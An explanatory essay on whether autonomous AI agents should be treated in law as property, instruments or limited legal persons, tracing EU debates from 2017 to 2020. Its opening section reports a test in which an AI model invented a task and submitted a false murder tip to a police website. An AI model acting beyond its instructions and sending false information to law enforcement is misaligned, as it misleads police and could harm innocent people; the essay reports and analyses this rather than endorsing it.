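# Legal categories for autonomous AI agents: property, instrument or limited legal person, and who is accountable under each

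## What is an AI agent in law, and why does its category matter?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods, writing to people or operating other computer systems, without a human approving each step. Such software sometimes does things nobody asked for, and who is accountable for the result depends partly on how a legal system classifies the software. The three main categories lawyers have proposed are property, an instrument through which a person acts, and a legal person with a limited set of rights and duties of its own.

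A small incident from 2026 illustrates most of the problem. On 18 July, the AI company Anthropic was running a test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performed them. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the model filled in the form for an unsolved murder, indicating that it might have information. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

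Two days after that call, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. The police, however, criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and said that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

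Anthropic is the obvious candidate to answer for the tip, because it was both the developer, which builds the model and supplies it to others, and the deployer, which puts the AI agent to work for its own purposes. But whoever set up the test had asked for example tasks on random pages, not a lie about a murder. The developer and deployer are often different companies. Suppose a marketing firm had been running the model, and a detective had believed the tip and searched an innocent person's home. The firm would say it never asked for such a tip, and the developer would say it did not know the firm was sending its model to that site.

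### Acting without supervision

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a goal, the model picks an action (such as opening a page or filling in a field), ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. In the Philadelphia test, people contributed nothing after the general instruction. The model came up with the task and wrote the tip.

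Engineers call software of this kind autonomous, which can mislead readers who know the word from moral philosophy. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses it for machines that take actions in the world "independently of direct human control". A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this technical sense, and we can ask who should pay for a vase it breaks without settling whether it has free will. Autonomy in this sense also comes in degrees, and people set the degree. A deployer can let an AI agent read web pages but not submit forms, cap its spending, or require human approval before it does anything irreversible. A court can ask whether people were careless in deciding how much to leave unsupervised.

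The word "agent" can be misleading, because in law an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position.

### Persons, things and reasons to pay

Western legal systems have long divided the world into persons and things. A legal person is a human being or an entity that can hold rights, owe duties, own assets, sue and be sued. It does not need a body or a mind; a limited company, for example, is a legal person. Things are what persons own and trade. Vans are things, as are horses for most purposes, and so is software.

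A thing cannot owe damages, because damages are a debt and only a legal person can owe a debt. If a judge ordered Claude Haiku 4.5 to pay the Philadelphia police $500 for a clerk's wasted afternoon, the model would have nothing to pay with. Any bank account it can operate belongs to somebody else, so a bailiff who emptied the account would be taking money from Anthropic or a customer, who may never have had a chance to argue the case. When a thing does harm, the claimant therefore has to find a person behind it and a legal reason why that person should pay.

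Fault liability, the usual starting point for accidents, requires showing that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally. A cyclist who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message has to pay for the broken wrist, but not if he was riding carefully and skidded on oil he couldn't see. AI agents cause the most difficulty for this kind of liability, because a deployer who took every sensible precaution owes nothing under it, however bad the outcome.

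Strict liability does not depend on fault. In many US states the owner of a dog that bites a visitor has to pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone and gave no sign that it would. Such rules usually cover particular things and activities, so they help someone harmed by an AI agent only if a legislature or a court extends them to such agents.

Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and the buyer gets scalded, the buyer must prove the defect and that it caused the burn, but need not prove that anyone at the factory was careless. Lawyers often treat this as a branch of strict liability, though that label is not entirely accurate, because deciding whether a *design* was defective can raise questions about reasonable care.

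Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else. The standard case is an employer's liability for an employee. If a delivery driver runs a red light on the job and hits a car, the delivery company pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well and did nothing else wrong. But the company is vicariously liable only if the driver committed a wrong, and it is far from obvious that software can commit a legal wrong.

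### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that AI breaks this scheme. He argued that with machines that learn, there will be harms for which no human can justly be held responsible. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and have control, meaning that they can freely decide to act and can choose among suitable alternatives.

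With ordinary machines, these conditions identify who is responsible. The operating manual states what the machine will do. An operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias uses a candle to show that the manual can be unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. Some accidents are nobody's fault. A technician who steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a twenty-minute signal delay is not to blame when it falls into a hole, and society bears the loss.

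The trouble with a learning machine is that nobody can write its manual. Matthias follows the programmer's loss of control from one technique to the next:

- In a conventional program a human has written every line, so anyone can inspect it and every error is some person's error.
- In a neural network, what the system has learned sits in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Its makers find out what it will do by testing it.
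- With reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, a machine that learns on the job must also make mistakes on the job. Errors stop being a flaw in the product and become a condition of its working.
- An autonomous agent acts out of its creator's sight, and the creator may hear of a fault only much later.

That last item describes the Philadelphia tip rather well.

Matthias's most useful example is a learning lift system in an office tower that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had been adjusting its own parameters since installation and that nobody could have predicted or prevented this wait. It may be possible to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, or that nearly all lifts perform well. Matthias accepts both points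 but replies that statistics don't guarantee what will happen in a single case. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

Having a human check everything a machine does can defeat the purpose of using it. Matthias gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the system. Similarly, a deployer who must approve each step an AI agent takes loses much of the reason for using one. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

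Matthias's argument is partly dated, because it relies heavily on machines that keep learning in use, whereas developers typically fix a language model's weights before release. The model's behaviour is still hard to predict, because its weights are hard to interpret and an AI agent on the open internet encounters pages its developer has never seen. The step from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody had control" looks weaker. Anthropic could hardly have predicted a false murder tip, but it could arguably have predicted that a model instructed to invent and perform tasks on random live websites would eventually submit something it should not, and it could have run the test on copies of websites instead. In a note, Matthias allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. It may well be the main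 point in a negligence case, since courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee harm of that general kind and do not require foresight of every detail.

The main reply to Matthias, which goes further, is that people often have to pay when they had neither control nor knowledge. The dog's owner did not foresee the bite, and the delivery company was nowhere near the red light. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, which makes the gap look wider than it would be in court. He concedes part of the reply in his notes, where he says that whether the lift case is legally interesting depends on a country's product liability rules, and that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. If the only worry is that victims will go unpaid, a legislature can specify who must pay them.

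I don't think this disposes of the problem, for two reasons.

The existing rules may not cover the executive's missed deal. It is a pure economic loss, meaning one that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property, and product liability seldom covers such losses. Matthias was also complaining about injustice, and a rule that makes blameless people pay does not obviously cure that. Defenders of strict liability answer that having to pay does not imply blame and is closer to a price for running something risky for one's own benefit.

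### What the category changes

The category of the AI agent affects which of these rules a claimant can use, and against whom.

- If the AI agent is property, the claimant looks to the people who made, sold, owned or used it, under the rules for defective products, dangerous things and careless conduct.
- If it is an instrument, its acts count as the acts of the person who works through it, so that person answers for them much as if they had acted themselves.
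- If it is a limited legal person, the AI agent itself owes the damages and pays them from assets or insurance that somebody has set aside, an idea that the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider in 2017 for the most sophisticated robots.

Property and instrument can overlap, since people often act through things they own. Limited personhood differs more from both because it adds a new debtor, the agent itself.

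Whether a new debtor would be an improvement depends on what accountability is for, and people use the word for at least three things, including compensation and deterrence. Compensation means that the injured person gets paid, which an insurer or a public fund can do as well as the wrongdoer. Deterrence means that whoever could have prevented the harm has a reason to take care next time, so it matters much more who pays. If a fund pays every victim and charges careful and careless deployers the same premium, victims are fully compensated, but the premium gives careless deployers no reason to take more care.

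The third is answerability, which requires someone who must explain what happened and whom others can sanction. Matthias opens with a similar idea, that to judge a person responsible is to say that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they are a proper target for reactions such as resentment and praise. An insurer's payment provides neither an explanation nor a proper target for these reactions. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but it is unclear how far that explanation reflects what led to the act, or what it would mean to punish the software.

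In Philadelphia, there was almost no loss to compensate. The police wanted prevention and earlier notice of the tip. Anthropic eventually notified the agencies involved, published its report and, according to Fortune, said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. None of the four kinds of liability would have helped the police much in getting that explanation sooner, because a claim for damages ordinarily requires a loss.

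## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017?

The best-known proposal to give machines their own legal status is one clause in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution adopted on 16 February. In the EU, the European Commission proposes legislation, and Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt it. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal, and Parliament used the resolution to request a directive on civil liability for robots. A directive is an EU law that each country writes into its own national rules. Parliament listed "electronic persons" last among six options for the Commission to study.

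### From working group to plenary

The work began on 20 January 2015, when Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI. The group included members of the industry, consumer protection and employment committees, and it consulted outside experts. The rapporteur, who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote, was Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg. Her draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), went much further than the final text. Some of the later confusion comes from people quoting the draft as if Parliament had adopted it.

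Six other committees gave opinions, and Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures, lists 926 amendments. The Legal Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. That text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), already contained the final wording of the clause on electronic persons.

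The best-reported dispute in the plenary was about jobs. Members removed the committee's suggestion to look into a tax on work done by robots, which pleased the robotics industry (Insurance Journal, 2017), and also rejected the idea of a basic income. Delvaux complained on Twitter of a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. Members also held separate roll-call votes on four recitals about robots' autonomy and liability, so that part was somewhat controversial too.

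Sources differ on the final vote count. Agence Europe and the Deccan Chronicle's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) give 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the European Parliament's Legislative Observatory, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. Parltrack reproduces that summary, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures. About two thirds of those taking part voted in favour according to the press figures, or three quarters according to the Observatory's.

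### The argument for new rules

Parliament gave its reasons in recitals, the lettered clauses beginning with "whereas" that open a resolution. Recitals Z to AI deal with liability. Put in a slightly different order, the core of the argument runs as follows:

1. Some robots can now learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions" (recital Z).
2. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user (AB).
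3. Robots cannot themselves be liable under existing law. The existing rules cover harm that a claimant can trace to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it (AD).
4. If the robot takes its own decisions, those rules will not identify the person who has to pay (AF).
5. This raises the question whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one (AC).

The recitals describe robots' "autonomy" as purely technological, so their argument does not depend on robots being conscious. It resembles Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, and both emphasize machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

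It also has a similar weakness, because its third step is incomplete. Parliament goes on to concede in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Yet it states in recital AF that the traditional rules "will not suffice", after only questioning in recital AB whether they do.

Parliament had a partial answer in recitals AH and AI, which concern the EU's 1985 directive on product liability. Parliament stated that the directive could cover only manufacturing defects. That reading looks too narrow. Under the directive, a product was defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and a badly designed product can fail that test too. The concern about learning robots in recital AI is harder to dismiss, because a robot may learn dangerous behaviour from its surroundings, and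 the claimant then has to show that it was defective when it left the manufacturer.

In Recital AG, Parliament extended the argument to contracts. It considered the traditional rules inapplicable to machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms, conclude the contract and decide whether to perform it.

Even if all of this is right, the move to a new category in recital AC does not follow, because a legislature can close a gap in the liability rules by changing those rules while robots remain things. The 2016 draft had a more direct route to legal status. In it, Delvaux called for rules on how a machine itself could be held "partly or entirely" responsible, and asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. In the adopted version, Parliament asked instead about the liability of "various actors" for what robots do, and dropped the list of possible categories.

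### What Parliament wanted from a liability law

Paragraphs 49 to 59 contain the requests on liability. Parliament asked for legislation covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, or until roughly 2027 to 2032.

In paragraph 52, Parliament proposed that a future law should not restrict the kind or amount of damages merely because "a non-human agent" caused the harm. Someone whose hip is broken by a delivery robot should be able to claim for the same lost wages and pain as if a careless cyclist had broken it. Parliament made an exception for damage to property, so the law could cap the claim for a laptop broken in the same fall. The paragraph would do little for the executive in Matthias's lift example, because where the law refuses to compensate a missed deal, it usually does so whether a human or a machine caused the delay.

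Delvaux's draft had made strict liability the rule, but Parliament's final text left the basis of liability open. In paragraph 53, members asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a risk management approach after an in-depth evaluation. Under paragraph 54, strict liability requires proof only of the damage and of a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. The risk management approach in paragraph 55 focuses on the person who was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, even if that person was not negligent.

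Parliament presented strict liability and risk management as alternatives, but a legislature could combine them by making the person best placed to control a risk strictly liable for it. This is possible because strict liability, as paragraph 54 describes it, determines what the victim must prove without naming a defendant, and the risk management approach in paragraph 55 identifies whom to sue.

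Paragraph 56 covers how to share responsibility among several people. Delvaux's draft proposed that the more autonomous a robot was, or the more it could learn, the less responsibility other parties should bear, although a longer education would increase the responsibility of its "teacher". A company could therefore have reduced its liability by making its robot more autonomous. In the version Parliament adopted, greater autonomy, greater learning capability and longer training all increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer.

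The final version is still hard to apply. Parliament wanted to distinguish between skills that come from training and skills that come from the robot's own learning, but it is unclear where to draw that line with a modern AI model. It is also unclear who the trainer is when one company trains the model and another writes the instructions for a particular job. In the same paragraph, Parliament noted that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

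### The six options

In paragraph 59, Parliament called on the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. It gave six examples:

- (a) Compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, taken out by producers or owners, as with cars.
- (b) A compensation fund that would do more than pay for damage without insurance cover.
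- (c) Limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a compensation fund, or who joins with others in taking out insurance.
- (d) A choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a one-off fee and regular contributions.
- (e) An individual registration number for each robot, linking it to its fund in an EU register.
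- (f) A new legal status "in the long run", that of electronic person, for at least the most advanced autonomous robots, which would make them "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The committee's version had a seventh option, a procedure for consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers, which is missing from the adopted text.

Options (b) to (e) together already come close to a legal entity, though option (f) gets nearly all the attention. Suppose a courier company's robot crushes a parked bicycle. The cyclist looks up the number on the robot's side in the register, which shows what kind of fund stands behind the robot, how much it will pay for damage to property, and who contributed to it, such as the manufacturer and the courier company. The cyclist claims against the fund, and the contributors' own liability is limited. A limited company works in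 much the same way for its creditors. It is listed in a public register and has its own pool of assets, and its shareholders normally risk only what they put in.

The comparison omits that a fund under option (d) would serve a whole category of robots or all of them, which makes it more like an insurance pool than a company. It also omits that option (f) would make the robot the debtor, while options (b) to (e) would not.

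The draft's proposal resembled a company even more closely. Under its version of option (b), the fund could have received investments, donations and payments to robots for their services, so a robot could in effect have earned money towards its own debts. Parliament deleted that half of the sentence, so the remaining text describes a fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation, without specifying what else it would do.

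Parliament also removed a useful detail from option (c), which in the draft capped only claims for property damage at the limit of the fund. The adopted version does not make this distinction. The best reading is probably that compensation for injuries would remain uncapped, because option (e) still refers to limits on liability "in case of damage to property" and paragraph 52 also supports this. But if an injured person's claim exceeds the fund and the contributors have limited liability, someone else has to pay the rest, and Parliament did not say who.

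### Common misreadings

Parliament asked the Commission to examine the implications of electronic personality as one of several options, but did not recommend it. The idea appears only in paragraph 59 of the resolution. The annex, which sets out what the requested directive should contain, includes compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund for liability, but does not mention electronic persons. People have often described the resolution as a vote to make robots persons, but Parliament did not have the power to do that, and the Commission did not have to follow its recommendations, as the Deccan Chronicle noted at the time.

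Parliament's wording on electronic persons mentions only responsibility for damage, though it has also been misread as giving robots rights. The draft did refer to electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", and MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017) quoted those words in January 2017 as what the committee had just approved. But the European Parliament report from that vote has the later wording. The status would still involve some rights in practice. An electronic person that had to pay damages would presumably need some capacity to hold assets. Parliament also suggested "possibly" applying the status where robots deal with third parties independently, which might mean letting them make contracts. These rights would exist so that robots could pay debts and do business, not because robots have interests of their own.

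The resolution also kept humans responsible. Paragraph 56 placed responsibility on humans at present, and paragraph 3 called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Option (f) could arguably let companies escape liability one day, depending on how much money backed the electronic person, and critics soon raised that objection.

Parliament asked for a definition of smart robots that would leave out most AI agents in use in 2026. The definition was to be based on five characteristics: autonomy through sensors or data exchange, learning (optional), adaptation to the environment, the absence of biological life, and "at least a minor physical support". Most of today's agents, including the one that sent the false murder tip in Philadelphia, are software with no body. If the computer running the software counted as physical support, the requirement would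 exclude nothing. The requirement is odd because Parliament's recitals on liability refer to "robots or AI", and because the machines it described as negotiating and concluding contracts would not need a body.

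## Why was electronic personality rejected?

The Commission never proposed a legal status for robots, and by October 2020 Parliament had turned against the idea too. Some of the critics' objections apply to any form of legal personality for machines, and others only to versions that nobody had seriously proposed. The simplest and most influential objection was that every robot already has a person or company behind it who can pay, so the law does not need to invent another. That helps victims only if some rule makes that person or company pay, and the EU has adopted only part of what the critics recommended.

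### Empty shells and careless owners

While considering Delvaux's draft, the Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a study of it from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. In the resulting study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she called electronic personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

Nevejans reasoned that the law might give personality to something non-human either because it resembles us, as animal campaigners argue when they point to animals' capacity to suffer, or because it needs a legal life, as a company does. Delvaux's draft did not rely on robots having feelings, so Nevejans focused on the comparison with companies. A company can act in law only because humans represent it, and without them it is an "empty shell". If a human represents the robot in the same way, she argued, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction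 that achieves nothing. If no human does, the law would be treating a machine without consciousness or will as an actor in its own right, which she thought impossible then and probably for a long time to come.

Neither half of this dilemma is conclusive. A company is also a fiction with humans behind it, yet it is very useful, mainly because it keeps its assets and debts separate from its owners'. Whether robots should have the same separation is debatable, but it would serve a purpose. The other half assumes that a legal actor needs a mind of its own, but companies are legal actors without one.

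Nevejans also warned that electronic personality would bring unwanted rights. She asked whether an agricultural robot could demand leave, or whether a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. The draft's passages on rights and on payments to robots raised such questions, but the final resolution included neither. A legislature that creates a legal person also decides which rights it has, which is why a limited company can own property but cannot marry or draw a pension.

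Her practical argument has lasted better. She thought that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than a new kind of person. That counts against every form of electronic personality whose purpose is to get victims paid. She wanted only human beings to be liable, and suggested that a designer or producer should answer for errors in design or production, and a user or owner for harm the robot did in use or while it was still learning. If a series of shops had hired a self-learning robot and nobody could tell which one had taught it a dangerous habit, the company that rented it out would be liable unless the evidence pointed elsewhere. This answers Matthias's responsibility gap, at least for compensation, because someone is liable even when nobody can trace the cause.

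The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and other civil society groups, objected on different grounds. It adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions (EESC, *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017, the Polish version in the EU's Official Journal). Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, wanted a "human-in-command" approach in which "machines remain machines" (EESC, *Artificial Intelligence*). The committee again opposed legal personality in a position paper, warning that it would undermine the preventive effect of liability law, create a moral hazard for both developers and users of AI, and allow abuse (EESC, 2019).

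Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Suppose a courier company is deciding whether to buy better sensors for its delivery robots. If the company pays for every injury, the sensors may be worth the money. If each robot pays from a small fund of its own, the company saves little by preventing a serious accident, so it may buy cheaper ones. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told Raconteur that electronic personality could let companies "slime out of their responsibilities".

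This is a serious objection, but the problem comes from limited liability rather than personality. Option (c) in Parliament's 2017 list would have created the same hazard without making robots legal persons, because it would have limited the liability of anyone who paid into a fund. Conversely, a legislature could create electronic persons and make the deployer pay whatever the robot's assets did not cover. That would remove most of the hazard and most of the reason a company might want the status.

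### The open letter of 2018

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI, and Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots. She wrote an open letter to the Commission to prevent this, as she explained in a call for signatures in *AI and Robotics* (Nevejans, 2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medical science and ethics had signed by mid-April (Euronews, 2018). By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of them.

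Nevejans told her colleagues that Parliament had proposed legal personality for robots, and Delvaux replied that it had only asked the Commission to study the implications. Hansens reported in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that Delvaux had personally preferred to put responsibility on whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

The signatories rejected the premise that nobody could prove liability for damage by autonomous robots, which they attributed to an inflated idea of what robots could do, "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They then argued that no existing legal model would suit a robot, considering the natural person, the company and the trust. The full text is in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*.

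The signatories argued that if a robot's status followed that of a natural person (a human being), the robot would have human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. They thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The RENFORCE post presumes they had two reasons, that robots do not share the history and philosophy behind human rights and that rights for robots might restrict those of people. This argument applies only to giving robots the full status of a human being, whereas Parliament had asked about a status for paying damages. An entity can also have some of these rights without having all of them. The Convention's first protocol protects the property of companies, for example, but this does not give them a right to marry.

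The objection to the company model was that a company has humans to represent and direct it, and a robot does not. This rules out an electronic person with nobody in charge, but not one with a named human representative, which a legislature could require for registration. The objection also fits badly with the start of the letter. If robots are much less autonomous than Parliament supposed, a human usually directs them and could represent them. Nevejans could reply, as in her study, that the status would then be pointless, but this raises again the question of whether separate assets have any use.

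In a trust, a trustee holds and manages assets for somebody else's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are very complex, require specialised skills, would not solve the problem of liability and would still need a human trustee as a last resort. The objection about complexity applies only to the trust model. The need for a trustee is a drawback only for someone who wants to remove humans altogether, and a victim might find it reassuring. Under English law a trust is not a legal person, so this model is better understood as an alternative to electronic personality, in which a trustee would hold money to compensate accident victims and the robot would legally remain a thing.

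Together, these three claims show at most that a legislature cannot copy an existing status unchanged, so they do not rule out every form of personality. The letter's opening claim is much broader. If existing persons can always be made to pay, a new debtor is unnecessary under any model. The signatories asserted this but did not develop the argument.

Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, argued that the debate also confused legal personhood, which means having rights and duties of one's own, with the ability to create rights and obligations in business. Roman law treated enslaved people as things, yet they played a crucial part in trade. A legal system could likewise give effect to robots' deals without making robots persons, so refusing them personality does not settle whether it should. Pagallo thought lawmakers should settle such questions through experiments, such as Japan's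 special zones for testing robots, rather than turn them into political disputes.

At a seminar in Utrecht that May, the lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create any form of legal personality for robots, according to the RENFORCE Blog. The EU can harmonise national laws where the internal market requires it, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be hard to introduce on that basis. The objection does not apply to a member state creating the status in its own law.

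The Commission published its strategy on 25 April 2018. As Pagallo noted, the strategy did not mention electronic persons, and the Commission instead promised ethical guidelines and guidance on product liability. The letter may have contributed to this omission, though the Commission may never have been close to proposing electronic personality.

### The car that owes the damages

The most careful case against personality came from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission set up to examine liability law. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) concludes in finding 8 that liability law can work without making autonomous systems legal persons.

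They conceded more than the signatories of the open letter had. They wrote that legal personality comes in many forms, and that the law treats even children differently from adults. Companies have only a limited set of rights and obligations, and in theory an electronic person could have obligations and no rights. This answers the worry that robots would claim salaries. But an electronic person with only obligations would be useless in practice, because it could not own anything and so could not pay damages.

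The group rejected electronic personality mainly because it thought the risk of harm from even fully autonomous machines is generally "attributable to natural persons" or to companies and other entities that the law already treats as persons. Where it is not, the group preferred new laws directed at individuals to a new category of person. Such a law could require whoever runs a delivery robot to compensate anyone it injures. But a risk can be attributable to a deployer who chose to run the machine, even if the deployer owes nothing because it was not careless. The group's argument therefore depends on legislatures passing new laws where existing ones fall short.

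The group also reasoned that somebody would have to assign funds to an electronic person so that victims could claim against it. Those funds would cap liability, because a victim could not collect more than the robot had. From experience with companies, the group expected victims to try to get around the cap by "piercing the electronic veil" and suing the people behind the robot. The phrase adapts "piercing the corporate veil", the legal term for when a court disregards a company's separate personality and makes its owners pay. For the liability to have real substance, the robot would also have to be able to acquire assets on its own, so legislators would need to decide what property it could own and how it could make transactions.

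The group gave the example of a fully autonomous car that is liable for accidents in place of its operator. Victims get paid only if someone insures the car or gives it assets, and the group asked who would do so. Suppose the car has €100,000 and does €600,000 worth of damage to a cyclist. The cyclist collects €100,000 and has a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car for the other €500,000. If the car can pay the whole sum, the cyclist is no worse off than under the existing rules, but then the car's personality is "a mere formality".

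The example works well for cars because European countries already have liability and insurance rules that usually compensate traffic victims without making the car itself liable. It works less well for harm that existing rules leave uncompensated. If an AI agent's mistake costs a stranger money and nobody was careless, even a modest fund would give that stranger more than they can get now. Still, victims would benefit from the money behind the electronic person, not from its legal status, and a law requiring the deployer to pay or insure would provide that money without creating a new legal person.

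The group confined its conclusion to liability. It took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

The group recommended filling the gaps with strict liability for the "operator", the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. There may be two operators. The owner of an autonomous car is the frontend operator because they decide when and where to drive, while a company that continuously supplies the car's navigation and software updates is the backend operator. If there are two, the group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever had more control over the risk.

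This recommendation was narrower than the general finding on personality. The group was thinking mainly of vehicles, drones and robots moving through public places, and it noted that strict liability typically excludes pure economic loss. So an AI agent that only sends messages or places orders would usually fall outside the recommendation. For other technology, the group relied on duties to choose, monitor and maintain a system properly, product liability, and a parallel with an employer's liability for human helpers.

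### Parliament turns to operators

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a new resolution on liability, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Paragraph 7 states that it is not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. This was only a limited reversal, since Parliament had never endorsed the status.

In paragraph 7, Parliament observed that harm involving AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". It accepted much of Matthias's point, conceding that it may be impossible in practice to trace a harmful act back to a particular human input or design decision. It argued that holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk would get around this problem. A victim would then need to identify only the people running the system, not the decision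 that caused the accident.

Parliament's draft regulation kept the Expert Group's frontend and backend operators but changed how they shared liability. A victim could claim full compensation from any operator, without having to work out whether the company using the robot or the company behind its software had more control. The operators would then divide the compensation among themselves according to how much control each had. The draft also covered "physical or virtual" activity, so it included software without a body, unlike the definition of smart robots that Parliament had asked for in 2017.

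The draft divided AI systems into high-risk systems, which the Commission would list in an annex, and all others. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Their only defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control. They could not escape liability by proving that they had been careful or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

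For all other systems, liability would depend on fault, but the law would presume fault unless the operator disproved it. An operator could do so by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. Here too, an operator could not escape liability merely by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. But a careful operator of an ordinary AI agent would owe nothing even if the agent did serious harm, so Parliament's plan would have narrowed the responsibility gap for most of today's AI agents without closing it.

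Even under strict liability, an operator would pay at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. These limits were totals for everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If a driverless minibus injured five people and each had losses of €800,000, their claims would total €4 million, twice the limit, so each person would receive €400,000.

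Parliament rejected electronic persons a year after the Expert Group had criticised them for capping liability, yet it proposed a cap of its own. Parliament's cap was a fixed amount backed by compulsory insurance, while an electronic person's would depend on how much money its creators chose to give it. But Parliament's proposal shows that compensation can be capped without giving machines legal personality, and it is hard to reconcile with Parliament's request in 2017 that victims should not get less merely because a machine had hurt them.

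### The case for a digital person

A month after the vote, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued on the European Law Blog that Parliament had diagnosed the problem well but was wrong to reject legal personality for AI. They wanted a "digital person" that closely resembled a company.

Papakonstantinou and de Hert's main argument concerned the victim's position. A single AI system may involve many developers, deployers and users in several countries, linked by complicated contracts. An ordinary person would need expensive legal and technical help to discover which of them was liable. If the AI system were a legal person, the victim would have one identifiable entity close at hand to sue. They therefore claimed that personality would strengthen liability, whereas the EESC had expected personality to weaken it.

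They also objected to a recital in the draft regulation, where Parliament had insisted that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Companies have no conscience either, they pointed out, and humans would run a digital person just as they run a company. Their other argument was that legal personality is flexible. Once AI systems were persons, tax law, employment law and criminal law could each treat them in its own way, as each already does with companies.

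The point about conscience is correct but barely weakens Parliament's position, because paragraph 7 does not depend on it. The point about finding a defendant is stronger, but under Parliament's plan a victim could already claim the full amount from any one operator, and a public register of operators would help the victim find one. Papakonstantinou and de Hert did not explain where the digital person would get its money, which was the Expert Group's central difficulty. A digital person without money could not compensate victims, even if they could easily find it.

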